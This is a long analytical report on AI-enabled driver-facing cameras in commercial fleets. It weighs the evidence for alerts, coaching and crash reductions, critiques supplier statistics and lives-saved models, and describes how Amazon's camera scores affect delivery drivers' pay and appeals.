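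Four workers then agreed to a closer study. After six weeks of data collection, they received six weeks of coaching, weekly scores and access to their own speeding and braking events. According to the article, speeding fell by 60% and aggressive driving by 50%. Andrew Miller, a researcher on the project, said monitoring alone was not necessarily effective, but "with the inclusion of some sort of accountability then you see the change".

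Four volunteers are too few to support a figure like 60%, especially as people who volunteer may be keener to improve than other drivers. The study shows that drivers can be coached on speed and braking without being filmed, but it cannot show the same for phone use or drowsiness, which telematics doesn't detect.

Prompt, specific coaching may help drivers even when no manager delivers it. Geotab's *VTTI study shows automated driver training reduced risky driving* describes a 66-week Virginia Tech pilot with 92 city fleet drivers in the south-eastern United States. After about a year of baseline data, software began assigning training to drivers who sped, braked hard, accelerated quickly or took corners too fast. Hard braking and hard cornering fell significantly. Geotab is a telematics company with an interest in the result.

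Automotive Fleet (2025) reports on a University of California, San Diego study in which personalised coaching changed behaviour more deeply and for longer than conventional training. It recommends a mix of in-cab coaching, self-coaching and sessions with a manager. The reported finding doesn't show whether alerts or managers are more effective.

### What changes with AI alerts

An AI alert could be more effective than the NIOSH warning light because it can sound while the driver is still holding the phone and can name the problem. The light flashed only after a harsh manoeuvre, and the driver had to work out why. The lights' failure to beat the control group is therefore weak evidence against AI alerts, though it isn't evidence for them either.

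Research on fatigue comes closest to testing a modern system. Seeing Machines sells Guardian, a camera that monitors fatigue and distraction and warns the driver with sound and vibration. Staff at a monitoring centre also notify the driver's manager. Seeing Machines' *Importance of real time in cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* (2025) summarises a 2017 study by Michael Fitzharris and colleagues, one of whom works for the company. Fitzharris and colleagues compared the two kinds of feedback in real commercial driving, and fatigue events fell significantly when the manager was also notified.

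That agrees with the NIOSH finding, although the manager's role is different. A manager who learns at 3 a.m. that a driver is nodding off can tell the driver to stop and rest, whereas coaching a week later can only affect future trips.

Newer figures on alerts that don't involve a manager come mainly from suppliers. In February 2025 two Swedish companies, Smart Eye, which makes driver monitoring software, and Greater Than, which analyses driving risk, published the first results of a joint project. S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *Smart Eye and Greater Than unveil impact of ADDW alerts* reports that AI-based alerts can lower crash risk by 10%, but only temporarily. The figure describes risk and does not show that actual crashes fell by 10%.

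Teletrac Navman advertises a study of 18 vehicles that ran for two weeks without its driver feedback and then two weeks with it. The study was long enough to show whether drivers react to a new device, but much too short to show whether they get used to it.

AI detection also makes these studies harder to interpret, because the product being tested often supplies the data. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that a camera catches 95% of real phone use and wrongly flags 2% of moments without it. If drivers use a phone in 10 of every 1,000 moments, the camera records about 29 events. If they halve their phone use, it records about 25, so the dashboard shows a fall of about 16% instead of 50%.

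Errors can also make a system look better than it is. Drivers may learn to hold the phone in their lap, where the software often misses it, and a fleet that raises its threshold from five seconds to nine will immediately record fewer events, even if its drivers behave the same. Bell and colleagues avoided much of this by using a fixed research trigger separate from the commercial one. An AI trial would need an equivalent, such as outside reviewers coding footage chosen at random rather than by the software.

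The older studies also provide little evidence about the behaviours that AI cameras are meant to catch. In Hickman and Hanowski's trial, the recorders captured only 23 events linked to a phone across 2.2 million miles, too few to measure any change in phone use at those carriers.

### The lens, the alert or the conversation

Being filmed probably does little on its own to change how people drive. Every vehicle in the NIOSH study had a driver-facing camera, including those in the control group. While the other groups received feedback, the share of the control group's clips showing an unbelted driver rose from 31% to 40%, even though both companies required seat belts. The study had no group without cameras, however, so being filmed may still have a small effect.

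An alert alone might change how people drive, but nobody has shown this convincingly. The best controlled test used a system that alerted drivers with a silent light and could not detect phones, and the newer claims come from companies selling the product.

Coaching has the strongest support, but the successful programmes combined several things. In the NIOSH study, supervisors had training from the supplier, video to show, a weekly target and an invitation to a conference call every two weeks. Drivers knew that their supervisor would see serious clips. Some of the effect may come from drivers learning what they did wrong, and some from expecting a manager to notice next time. Miller's word "accountability" covers both. A union would see these as very different things to agree to, but Bell and colleagues' data cannot separate their effects.

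Fleets that buy cameras without making time for coaching are unlikely to achieve the reductions in these studies. Video matters most for phone use, unworn seat belts and fatigue. The oil-field test and the Geotab pilot suggest that vehicle data may be enough for speeding and hard braking.

A large fleet could test AI alerts properly without new technology by putting the same cameras in every cab and randomly assigning depots to silent recording, alerts only, or alerts with coaching. The fleet would find it harder to give outside researchers the footage and let them publish the result even if the alerts made no difference.

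## Do the cameras reduce crashes?

Driver-facing cameras probably prevent some crashes when managers use them for coaching, but no published study appears to have measured this against a proper comparison group. The trials in the previous section counted risky-driving events. Claims about crashes come mostly from suppliers' figures on their own customers and from models that estimate the drop in deaths from the drop in events.

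### Why a fleet can't tell from its own numbers

Crashes are rare, so a fleet's yearly total varies a lot by chance. A hypothetical fleet of 500 trucks that drives 50 million miles a year and has 0.7 crashes per million miles would average 35 crashes a year. If it installed cameras that prevent 20% of crashes, it should expect 28 the next year.

For rare, independent events, a yearly count typically differs from its average by about the square root of that average. The difference between the two years therefore typically varies by about √(35 + 28), or eight crashes, more than the seven the cameras prevented. The fleet could easily see no improvement, or a 40% improvement, when the true effect is 20%.

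To have an 80% chance of detecting a real 20% fall in crashes (80% statistical power) at the usual 5% significance level, a before-and-after study needs about 350 crashes in the first period and 280 in the second. A fleet with about 35 crashes a year would need ten years without cameras and ten years with them. Ten such fleets together would need one year of each. Real fleets need more data, because weather, freight volumes and staff turnover also change from year to year.

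By the same arithmetic, a very large effect would be easy to confirm. If cameras cut crashes by 73%, this fleet would go from 35 crashes to nine or ten, a drop that luck alone would almost never produce. One mid-sized carrier and an outside statistician could check such a claim within two years.

### Samsara's 73%

Samsara's October 2025 report covers customers' first 30 months, mainly at more than 2,600 fleets with at least 175 vehicles. Crashes per million miles fell 37% across those fleets and 73% at the ones using Samsara's full system of dual-facing cameras, in-cab alerts and coaching. When Samsara grouped fleets by camera type alone, the rate fell 19% with road-facing cameras and 39% with dual-facing ones.

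The fleets chose their own equipment, so part of each gap may reflect the kind of company that buys more of it. A carrier that sets aside managers' time for coaching probably also hires and trains more carefully. Kelly Soderlund, Samsara's head of insights, made a related point about why large fleets gained most, telling James Menzies for *Report validates safety benefits of AI-enabled dash cams* that they are "better at enforcement" and have more resources.

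The dates are a bigger problem. Samsara included fleets that first bought its software between January 2022 and December 2025, and it tracked their safety from January 2023 to June 2025. Month 1 is a fleet's first full month on the platform, so only fleets that bought in about December 2022 could supply data for both month 1 and month 30. Fleets that bought earlier in 2022 could supply month 30 but not month 1, and the reverse was true for fleets that bought later.

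If Samsara kept to those dates, its 30-month result mostly compares one set of fleets with another, and for the few fleets in both sets it compares a January with a June. The dates may be imprecise, since the purchase period ends two months after Samsara published the report. Even so, Samsara would need to explain which fleets supplied the baseline before anyone could rely on the 73%.

Customers who cancel can cause the same kind of error. Suppose five fleets have 1.0 crashes per million miles and five have 0.5, with equal mileage. The average is 0.75. If the five riskier fleets cancel, the average falls by a third, to 0.5, even though nobody drives any better. Safe fleets might cancel instead, which would bias the result the other way. Samsara does not explain how it treated customers who left.

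Another common error is ignoring regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad period to be followed by a more ordinary one. If the invented fleet bought cameras after a year with 45 crashes, it should expect 35 the next year, a 22% fall, even if the cameras did nothing. Samsara's main figures partly avoid this problem because the baseline month comes after the purchase, though they could understate the effect if drivers improve as soon as the cameras arrive. Its customer stories don't avoid it. Trans Proxim Froid, a French refrigerated haulier, had a high number of accidents before it bought the system and reported 80% fewer afterwards.

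Fleets also change other things when they install cameras. Samsara itself suggests that training and communication around the launch may explain some of the fast early improvement.

Samsara's analysis of federal safety scores suggests that much besides the cameras was changing. It compared the 30 months before adoption with the 30 months after and reported averages for "improving customers", which leaves out any that got worse. The largest gain was 83% in the score for drug and alcohol violations, which a dashcam does little to affect. Either the selection of improving fleets produced that gain or those fleets were improving their safety practices generally, and both explanations could apply to crashes too.

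Samsara also reports a correlation of −0.85 between months on the platform and the crash rate, but notes that this is association, not causation. Almost any steady decline in the crash rate would correlate strongly with time. Elsewhere in the report, Samsara omits this caution and tells fleet managers that dual-facing cameras "are more than twice as effective" at reducing crash rates. Samsara (2025) made much the same claim to New Mexico legislators in a handout that also included the 73% figure.

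### What other suppliers report

Motive (2026) reports that severe collisions, those involving a death, an injury or a towed vehicle, were running 9.5% lower in 2025 than a year earlier among long-haul, heavy-duty interstate fleets. Motive credits the spread of AI safety products but has no comparison group. The figure may not describe Motive's own customers, because the collision categories match the federal definition of a reportable crash and Motive used federal crash data for its breakdown by state.

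Federal crash counts for recent months tend to rise later as states send in their reports. In December, Motive reviewed data through October 2025, so some crashes were probably still missing. Late reporting could help explain the 42.6% one-year fall Motive gives for Florida, which would be extraordinary if it came only from changes in driving.

Motive also cites the federal estimate that all US traffic deaths fell 8.2% in the first half of 2025. Most of the drivers covered by that estimate were in private cars with no fleet camera. If deaths were falling 8.2% without cameras, the cameras would account for very little of the 9.5% fall in severe truck collisions, though the two figures measure different things.

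By contrast, Lytx's overall collision rate rose 4% in the same year, according to Work Truck's *Lytx 2026 Road Safety Report Reveals Critical Collision Trends* (2026). Severe crashes per mile fell 4% and moderately severe ones 41%, while minor collisions rose 5% and low-severity incidents 16%. These figures could be presented as success or failure, depending on the measure chosen.

The Lytx figures also cast some doubt on risky events as a stand-in for crashes. Near-collisions fell 23% from the previous year's record while collisions rose. Changes in Lytx's software or customers could have caused either movement, but if near-collisions predicted collisions, the two would normally rise and fall together. Motive expects near-collisions to replace collisions in 2026 as the main measure that fleets manage.

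Supplier case studies usually report larger effects. In a May 2026 headline, Work Truck credited Netradyne with 66% fewer at-fault crashes across Domino's franchises, five of which, with more than 1,000 vehicles, use its system. But cameras may lower the at-fault count without preventing crashes, because video can show that a driver was not to blame.

### How the lives-saved models work

In 2014 the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute estimated that Lytx's DriveCam programme could save 801 lives a year if every heavy truck and bus in the United States used it. Lytx commissioned the research. Soccolich and Hickman (2014), in *Potential Reduction in Large Truck and Bus Traffic Fatalities and Injuries*, started with a federal sample of police crash reports. They kept crashes that the truck or bus driver seemed to have caused, except those involving bad weather, mechanical failure, alcohol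 or drugs. They then assumed that DriveCam would prevent 75.5% of the remaining crashes, and scaled the result up to the national total.

| Fatal crashes | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sample | 98 | 100 | 138 |
| Kept as preventable | 22 | 27 | 44 |
| Multiplied by 0.755 | 16.6 | 20.4 | 33.2 |
| Share of the sample | 17.0% | 20.4% | 24.1% |
| National total | 3,512 | 3,568 | 3,568 (2011 figure reused) |
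| Estimated crashes prevented | 595 | 727 | 859 |

The average is 727 fatal crashes a year. The same steps applied to deaths give 801.

The weakest part of Soccolich and Hickman's estimate is the 75.5% reduction, which they applied to every truck and bus driver in the country. That figure is the fall in severe events among the 13 coached drivers at one carrier in Hickman and Hanowski's trial. The fall was not statistically significant and may partly be regression to the mean.

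They also assumed that a 75.5% fall in severe events means a 75.5% fall in fatal crashes. An event could count as severe because several lesser behaviours added up, and not all of those cause crashes. Using the same carrier's 37% fall in all events would cut the estimate from 801 lives to about 390. The lower estimate is no better founded, but it shows how much the result depends on the percentage chosen.

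The published confidence interval is also misleadingly narrow. For 2012, the 95% interval is 22.7% to 25.5% of fatal crashes. That range matches a calculation that uses all 3,568 fatal crashes nationally as the sample size, but the sample had only 138. Using 138 widens the interval to roughly 18% to 30%, without accounting for any uncertainty in the 75.5%.

Soccolich and Hickman call their result a best case because it assumes that every company follows the coaching programme. But their filter was cautious in places. For example, they excluded crashes at intersections where they could not assign fault. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association, which represents truckers who own their vehicles, criticised the study. Its spokeswoman, Norita Taylor, said it "relies on faulty methodology", Heavy Duty Trucking reported.

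The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, a research charity supported by American motoring clubs, paid for a second Virginia Tech estimate. Camden, Medina-Flintsch and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging Large-Truck Technology and Engineering to Realize Safety Gains*, used the same filter on crashes from 2010 to 2015. They asked a panel of six people to choose the effectiveness values rather than measuring them. The panel, drawn from a carrier, an insurer, two federal agencies, a safety consultant and a technology supplier, settled on a low of 20% and a high of 52.2%.

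The high value is the fall in recorded events at the second carrier in Hickman and Hanowski's trial, a doubtful result that depended on seat-belt use. The low value may be too cautious. It matches Soccolich and Hickman's estimate that cameras would prevent about 20% of all fatal truck and bus crashes. That 20% already excludes crashes the driver did not cause, so if the panel took its low value from this estimate, the 2017 calculation removes those crashes twice.

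Camden and colleagues then put a money value on the crashes prevented and divided it by the cost of the cameras. At average costs of $525 for hardware and $40 a month, fitting every large truck would return $1.73 to society for each dollar spent if the cameras prevented 20% of the crashes that truck drivers cause, and $4.51 if they prevented 52.2%. The benefits rise in proportion to the share of crashes prevented, so the break-even point is about 12%. With a lower value for each life saved, it rises to between 18% and 19%.

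This is the most useful result from the models, because it doesn't depend on the 801 figure being right. But the costs include very little coaching. On one supplier's advice, Camden and colleagues assumed that a quarter of drivers would need coaching in the first two months and only 1% after that. Coaching is the part of these programmes with the best evidence, so a fleet that coaches that little may not get the benefits.

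*Driver monitoring technology could prevent thousands of serious road injuries*, from Monash University in Australia, describes how Michael Fitzharris and colleagues estimated the benefits of a different kind of system. Under the Euro NCAP car safety programme's 2026 protocol, a camera watches the driver. If the driver is drowsy or distracted, the car warns them and makes its collision and lane-keeping systems more sensitive. If they don't respond, the car can stop itself. The researchers found that distraction and drowsiness contributed to around 40% of crashes that put someone in hospital. They then made an assumption about how often the technology would work and projected its effect as new cars replaced old ones in the state of Victoria.

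One estimate is that built-in driver monitoring would prevent or lessen nearly 40,000 serious-injury crashes over 30 years, with benefits 21.8 times the cost. Like the American models, this estimate depends heavily on how effective the technology is assumed to be. It also covers only cars and light commercial vehicles that can brake for the driver, without a manager having to see anything. Even if it is right, it supports built-in monitoring much more than employers' cameras.

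### The electronic-log rule

US regulators made a similar forecast about electronic logging devices, which record truckers' driving hours and are harder to falsify than paper logs. In 2015 the Department of Transportation predicted that requiring the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year by reducing fatigue. The rule took effect in December 2017 and covered nearly all long-haul trucks.

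*Unintended responses to IT-enabled monitoring* (Scott, Balthrop and Miller, 2021) studies the federal rule requiring electronic logging devices in trucks. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the rule changed little for them. The paper uses eight of these carriers as a control group and compares their trend with that of smaller carriers that had waited. Its data cover four million roadside inspections and every federally recorded crash from January 2017 to the start of September 2018.

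The federally mandated monitoring devices were built to enforce the hours rules, and violations of those rules fell 43% at carriers with a single truck, according to Walton College's *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*. But violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding and following too closely, rose 26% at those carriers. Crashes at small carriers did not fall relative to large ones and may have risen. Heavy Duty Trucking reported that crashes rose 11.6% for independent owner-operators and 9% for carriers with two to 20 trucks, although the journal article's conclusions are more cautious.

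Scott and colleagues explain this with a theory from criminology called offence displacement, in which people who can no longer break one rule break another instead. Truckers who earn by the mile have a reason to drive faster if they can no longer hide an extra hour of driving.

The study is limited because strict enforcement began only in April 2018, which leaves five months of data, and because eight giant carriers are an imperfect control for people who own one truck. But FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reports that the government could not confirm any safety improvement either.

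Unlike a log, a camera system can also detect speeding and tailgating, so drivers would find this switch harder to make, but the schedule that made them hurry would remain. The study also gives direct reason to doubt the models, because the government had predicted 1,844 fewer crashes on the basis of better compliance with a safety rule.

### Camera sales and national crash figures

Berg Insight estimates that the number of fleet cameras in North America more than tripled between 2020 and 2025. The National Safety Council, an American safety charity, estimates that deaths on US roads fell 12% in 2025. These estimates alone don't show that the cameras reduced deaths.

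Crashes involving large trucks account for roughly one in eight US road deaths, so truck cameras alone could have cut road deaths by 12% only by preventing nearly every fatal truck crash. Motive's figures show severe truck collisions falling by less than a tenth. Something else was making the roads safer, and it presumably helped truckers too.

Deaths did not fall between 2011 and 2015, though fleets were buying event recorders throughout those years. Truck and bus crashes killed 4,018 people in 2011, and crashes involving large trucks alone killed 4,067 in 2015. This is weak evidence against the cameras, just as the 2025 figures are weak evidence for them. Mileage, the economy, speeds and automatic braking also changed, and a national total can't show whether trucks with cameras accounted for any change in crashes.

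### Counting crashes directly

According to Bell and colleagues, a small pilot that Lisk, Cruice and Pollard published in 2013 followed 37 short-haul fleet vehicles for three years before and three years after their owner introduced driver-facing cameras and coaching. Incidents fell 60%, and the cost of crashes fell 86%.

The pilot had no control group, and the researchers did not report whether the number of vehicles or the miles driven had changed. At the mileage and crash rate of the invented fleet, 37 trucks would have about eight crashes in three years. The pilot presumably also counted minor scrapes, so its total may have been higher. The cost figure is especially unreliable because, by the federal averages that Morris cites, one fatal crash costs about as much as 18 injury crashes. A single fatal crash in the first three years could account for nearly all of the 86% drop in cost.

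Bell and colleagues' own trial for NIOSH had a control group and would have been a far better source if it had covered crashes. But the supplier would not score collisions for severity because it was concerned about liability, which is understandable, since a jury could be shown its rating of a crash video. The researchers left collisions out of the analysis, so the strongest trial of camera-based coaching provides no evidence about crashes. The trial was probably too small to settle whether the cameras reduce crashes, but its collisions could have been pooled with those from other studies.

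Recent academic work hasn't established how many crashes the cameras prevent. For *Do Truck Safety Technologies Improve Driver Behavior?* (2026), Hazarika, Scott and colleagues interviewed 25 managers and followed up with drivers. They concluded that results depend heavily on how managers use the technology, and that drivers can become numb to constant alerts. This fits the evidence on coaching, but interviews can't measure the cameras' effect on crashes.

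### ATRI's study of 2026

On 17 June 2026, ATRI invited carriers to join a study called "Safety Impacts of In-Cab Monitoring", with responses due by 24 July, according to CDLLife's *Study to assess safety impacts of driver-facing cameras in commercial vehicles* (2026). The study may produce the first sizeable crash count that doesn't come from the camera suppliers, although ATRI is part of the trucking industry. Its results did not appear to be public in early December 2026.

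ATRI asks each carrier for data from its last full year before it had any driver-facing cameras and from a year when at least 98% of its trucks had them. For both years, carriers report their mileage and all crashes that meet the federal definition, split into fatal, injury and tow-away crashes. They also report traffic violations, seat-belt and phone violations, and alerts for speeding, hard braking and following distance.

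The form addresses some problems well. For each of nine other safety technologies, including automatic braking and road-facing cameras, carriers state whether they installed it before, during or after the driver-facing cameras. ATRI can therefore look for carriers that already had road-facing cameras and added only driver-facing ones. Those carriers provide the comparison that matters most to drivers.

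ATRI also asks how many crashes FMCSA ruled non-preventable. Video helps carriers win these rulings, so a carrier may have more crashes excused after it installs cameras. Only total crashes allow a fair comparison of its record before and after.

Other problems will be harder to fix. Carriers volunteer, and those with good results have more reason to answer. The form is for carriers that have fully deployed the cameras, so one that tried them and gave up would not normally take part. With only one "before" year, crashes may fall afterward simply through regression to the mean if a bad year prompted the purchase. Carriers also installed cameras at different times, so one may be comparing 2018 with 2020 and another 2023 with 2025.

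ATRI would get its control group from a second survey, which it plans to send to carriers without the cameras. If those carriers report data for the same years, ATRI can subtract the general trend. The two groups would still differ in the ways that led one to buy cameras and the other not to. A control group also raises the number of crashes needed. To detect a 20% effect, a study would need about 670 crashes per group in each period, or 19 fleets with cameras and 19 without, each like the invented fleet.

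### What a stronger design looks like

Traffic cameras that watch the public have been better tested than cameras that watch employees. Cheng, Dong and Pang, in *Automated Enforcement and Traffic Safety* (2025), studied a southern Chinese city of about 13 million people that installed AI cameras at intersections in stages. These cameras recorded continuously and could recognise up to 30 kinds of violation, while an older type took still pictures of red-light running and wrong-way driving.

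Cheng and colleagues followed 1,564 intersections over the 36 months from 2014 to 2016. They compared each intersection that had just received a camera with others that would not get one until after 2016. The city eventually selected all of them for cameras, so they were more alike than a camera site and a random intersection would be. Accidents in both groups followed similar trends in the months before installation, which suggests that the city had not simply picked places where accidents were already falling.

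Accidents fell by 8.3% on average near the AI cameras, and the reduction lasted. The older cameras had no significant effect on total accidents. Cheng and colleagues also tested randomly assigned imaginary installation dates and, as expected, found no effect. The accident counts came from police reports, so a change in what the cameras could detect could not create a false improvement.

The 8.3% effect is weak evidence about cameras in cabs, because automatic fines from a city differ from coaching by a supervisor. To detect an effect that small, a study would need about 2,200 crashes in each period before and after installation, which would take more than 60 fleets like the hypothetical one.

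A carrier could easily use the same design. It could randomly choose the order in which its depots get cameras, then use police reports or insurance claims to compare crashes at depots that have them with crashes at depots still waiting.

Suppliers could do something similar without installing anything. Samsara's 2,600 larger fleets must have at least 455,000 vehicles, and the company presumably knows when each fleet switched on the driver-facing lens, the alerts and the coaching. It could compare crash rates in fleets that switched on alerts this year with those in similar fleets that did so a year later. This would be weaker than assigning the dates at random, because the fleets would have chosen their own, but it would be a much better test than comparing a customer's thirtieth month with its first.

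## How does a camera alert become discipline or lost pay?

An alert costs drivers money when it counts toward a score tied to their bonuses, routes or jobs. Amazon's delivery vans are the clearest example, partly because contractors and drivers have shown reporters the scoring rules.

Most people who drive an Amazon van work for small companies called delivery service partners, which Amazon pays to deliver packages from its depots. In 2021 a partner typically employed 15 to 40 drivers, according to Vice's *Amazon’s AI Cameras Are Punishing Drivers for Mistakes They Didn’t Make* (2021). Transport Topics' *Amazon Delivery Firms Are Bailing Amid Rising Costs* reports that the programme had more than 4,400 firms by late 2025, most of them in the United States. Amazon suggests the routes, sets the standards and can replace a firm when its one-year contract ends. The firm hires, pays and disciplines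 the drivers.

### The camera and the consent form

Amazon's plan to put cameras in its delivery vans became public in February 2021, when the technology site The Information reported on an instructional video about them. In the video, an Amazon safety manager said the cameras reduced collisions and improved driving, according to Insurance Journal's *Amazon Plans Cameras with AI in Its Delivery Vans* (2021). The device, Netradyne's Driveri, has four lenses, one for the road, one for the driver and one for each side of the van. Amazon had it in more than half of its US delivery fleet by September 2021 and in nearly all Amazon-branded vehicles by February 2024.

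The software analyses the whole drive, but the device uploads only some of the video. Under Amazon's *Ground transportation privacy policy* (2023), it may upload footage when it detects an accident or a possible safety event, when it finds something useful for mapping, or when the driver chooses to upload. Amazon or the contractor can also request footage that the device has not yet overwritten. FreightWaves' *Amazon ditching plans to monitor delivery drivers for mask wearing* reports that the device stores up to 100 hours of footage, or about ten long shifts.

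In March 2021 Amazon required about 75,000 drivers to sign a biometric consent form or lose their jobs, according to Vice's *Amazon Delivery Drivers Forced to Sign ‘Biometric Consent’ Form or Lose Job* (2021). The form covered face scans to confirm who is at the wheel, as well as tracking of speed, braking, turns and following distance.

Vic, a driver in Denver, quit before the 23 March deadline. He told Avi Asher-Schapiro in *For this Amazon van driver, AI surveillance was the final straw* that he had driven for two years without an accident and that the choice was "a sort of coercion". The digital rights group EFF also objected that the form was a take-it-or-leave-it demand. In 2024, Amazon's notice for California drivers still warned that withdrawing consent could affect their eligibility to deliver. Drivers elsewhere have challenged camera face scans in court under biometric privacy laws.

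### From an event to a bonus

In 2021, Vice obtained an internal Amazon document that explained the scoring. Each event counted towards the driver's weekly score and produced a clip that both Amazon and the contractor could open. Amazon rated drivers from "fantastic" down to "poor" and combined their results into a weekly scorecard for the contractor. Safety and compliance made up 40% of that scorecard.

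| Measure | What counted as an event | Level for a "fantastic" score |
|---|---|---|
| Following distance | A gap of 0.6 seconds or less | 5 or fewer per 100 trips |
| Distraction | Looking down, looking at a phone or talking on one | Fewer than 5 per 100 trips |
| Signs and signals | Failing to stop fully at a stop sign, an illegal U-turn or running a red light (which counted as ten events) | 50 or fewer per 100 trips |

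The camera also counted speeding and unworn seat belts. Contractors had four weeks to practise before the camera's results affected their scores.

One owner told Vice that Amazon paid an extra 15 cents a package to a company with a "fantastic" score. Suppose a contractor sends out 25 vans six days a week, and each van delivers 200 packages. That makes 150 trips and 30,000 packages, so the bonus would be $4,500 a week. The company could have seven following-distance events a week and stay within the limit, but an eighth would put it over. If other cars cut off one of its drivers three times a day, that driver could have 15 events in five days, twice the whole company's allowance.

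The contractor therefore has a strong reason to press drivers about every event. After watching about 12 clips of somebody driving without a seat belt, one owner texted the team that the clips had cost several thousand dollars and that anyone with a single Netradyne event would lose their incentive pay. Jamie Gomez, a former driver in Texas, said his scores fell after the cameras arrived and he stopped winning prizes such as rain jackets. An Oklahoma driver said the usual response to an event was an angry phone call.

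Camera alerts affect shifts less directly. Top Priority Logistics' *Delivery Associate Metrics*, a contractor's guide for its drivers, warns that alerts can block the "fantastic" bonus, affect the company's insurance renewal and limit how many more routes Amazon gives it. If a company gets fewer routes, even its drivers with clean records may get fewer shifts. The contractor can also act against an individual driver, since Amazon's notice lets it use camera data "for employment purposes". Thousands of separate companies make these decisions, and nobody appears to have published a count of drivers who lost shifts or jobs this way.

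### Marked down for somebody else's driving

Vice interviewed six drivers in five states and the owner of a delivery company in Washington. A driver in Alabama said the camera recorded him as distracted when he checked his mirrors before changing lanes, and as following too closely when another vehicle cut in front of him. A Los Angeles driver known as Derek made the same complaint about cars cutting in as he prepared to turn right. The 0.6-second rule makes his account believable, because a van travels about 26 feet in 0.6 seconds at 30 mph, and a car that cuts in can easily leave less space than that.

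Stop signs caused many disputes. The Oklahoma driver said the camera mistook yield signs for stop signs and once reported a stop sign on a dirt road that had none. It also penalised drivers who stopped past the sign because a bush blocked their view. Several drivers had started stopping twice, once for the camera and once to see the road. *It's Always a Losing Game* (Sum, Shi and Fox, 2025) cites similar behaviour among London bus drivers, who changed how they drove to avoid flags or beat their previous scores.

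A handful of complaints cannot show how often the camera was wrong, and unhappy drivers are more likely to call a reporter. But false alerts are normal when a camera checks mostly innocent driving, as the earlier arithmetic showed, and even a few had a financial cost under Amazon's scoring.

### Appeals

Amazon said in 2021 that a team of its employees reviewed every event that a contractor appealed. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon’s AI cameras in delivery vehicles have some drivers crying foul* reports that Amazon also said a successful appeal removed the event from the scorecard. But four drivers and the Washington owner told Vice that in most cases they could not realistically appeal. The Los Angeles driver had tried without success. He said his company emailed Amazon to ask for the pictures behind flagged events and got no answer. The owner said reviewing all the events took too much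 work for the small chance that Amazon would overturn one.

Contractors have a reason to appeal an event when it decides a bonus, but little reason when they are well above or below the limit. In those weeks, an incorrectly recorded event may stay on a driver's record because correcting it earns the contractor nothing.

Appeals appear to have become easier since then. A guide from Top Priority Logistics tells drivers to appeal unfair alerts through the Driveri app, such as a distraction alert for adjusting the air conditioning. The guide is undated and, from its wording, seems to be British, so American drivers may not have the same process.

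### The senators' questions and Amazon's figures

On 3 March 2021, Senators Ed Markey, Elizabeth Warren, Bernie Sanders, Cory Booker and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, about the cameras in Amazon's delivery vans. The Hill's *Senators question Bezos, Amazon about cameras placed in delivery vans* reported that they argued the cameras could pressure drivers to rush their routes. ITPro's *Senators question the privacy of cameras in Amazon delivery vans* quoted their view that Amazon was building "a worker surveillance infrastructure". The senators also asked which third parties would receive footage.

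Later that month Markey told Asher-Schapiro that Amazon had not replied. No written reply to the five senators appears to be public. Amazon gave reporters the results of a pilot that covered more than two million miles from April to October 2020, and it has published newer figures.

| Reported fall | Pilot, given in March 2021 | September 2021 | February 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accidents or collisions | 48% | 48% | Nearly 40% |
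| Distracted driving | 45% | 75% | 89% |
| Driving without a seat belt | 60% | 60% | Not given |
| Stop-sign violations | 20% | 77%, including signals | Not given |

Amazon did not say what period it compared the pilot with or what counted as an accident. The pilot began in the first months of the pandemic, when unusually light traffic alone could have reduced accidents. At the rate of 0.7 crashes per million miles assumed for the invented fleet earlier, two million miles would produce only one or two crashes, so Amazon must have either counted many minor accidents or relied on very few serious ones.

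Later figures show smaller reductions in collisions than the pilot did. Amazon told Fortune (2023) that the reduction was 35%, and the 2024 figure of nearly 40% came in a letter to Senator Chris Murphy. These larger samples are probably a better guide than the pilot, though they have no comparison group. Recorded distraction fell more than twice as much as collisions. This could be because distraction causes only some collisions, but drivers had also learned what the camera counts, and some told Vice that they covered it with stickers.

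### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Amazon still uses the cameras. *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell's "1984" Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* (Rosenblum, 2026) describes drivers logging in to the delivery app by facial recognition and then driving under a Netradyne camera. Clips now go to the driver as well as to Amazon and the contractor, according to *Amazon Is Perfecting Total Surveillance of Its Workforce* (2026), a Jacobin opinion article by a former driver. This addresses a 2021 complaint that some drivers could not see the evidence against them.

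Contractors' finances remain under pressure. In late 2025 Transport Topics reported that Amazon was tightening the performance metrics that determine contractors' earnings. Amazon also announced that it would raise the basic payment to 12 cents a package from January 2026, the first increase since the programme began. Of the 23 owners interviewed, five had quit because they were earning less each year and four were happy with the programme. Amazon said that about 80% of the 648 contractors it had reviewed made at least $100,000 in annual profit.

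In September 2025 Amazon announced an AI assistant that analyses a contractor's business performance in seconds instead of hours. A manager who finds the lowest-scoring drivers that quickly could use the time saved to coach them, to watch the clips before blaming them, or to reprimand more drivers.

Since 2025, Amazon's Relay programme has offered independent freight carriers different terms, with free cameras from Motive or Netradyne and a bonus of two to five cents per collision-free mile, for example $5,500 for a carrier that drives 200,000 miles. Amazon Relay (2026) says the supplier reports only collisions and whether the camera is on, and that Amazon will not use the data to manage individual drivers.

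A collision bonus avoids many disputes about mirrors and yield signs, because a camera is much less likely to wrongly report a collision than a glance. But the carrier still has its own camera data. One carrier quoted by Amazon gave half of its quarterly safety bonus to the drivers with the highest safety scores and spent the other half on maintenance. Amazon doesn't rank those drivers, but its money helps fund the bonuses based on their ranking.

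#### Who is the employer?

A driver who wants to bargain over the camera needs to know which company is responsible for it. Amazon (2024) told Senator Chris Murphy that it "is not the employer" of its contractors' drivers, but that contractors must meet its safety standards or face termination. In a follow-up letter, more than 30 Democratic and Republican senators disputed Amazon's claim that it is not the employer, citing the cameras and compulsory consent forms as evidence that it controls the drivers (Office of Senator Chris Murphy, 2024).

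The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency that enforces private-sector labour law, examined the same question in the case of Battle-Tested Strategies, an Amazon contractor in Palmdale, California. The contractor's 84 drivers had joined the Teamsters union, and they lost their jobs when Amazon ended the contract. In August 2024 the agency found that Amazon was a joint employer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Delivery drivers at third-party company in Palmdale are Amazon employees, NLRB finds* (2024). The finding led to a formal complaint and hearings, but not to a ruling by the board.

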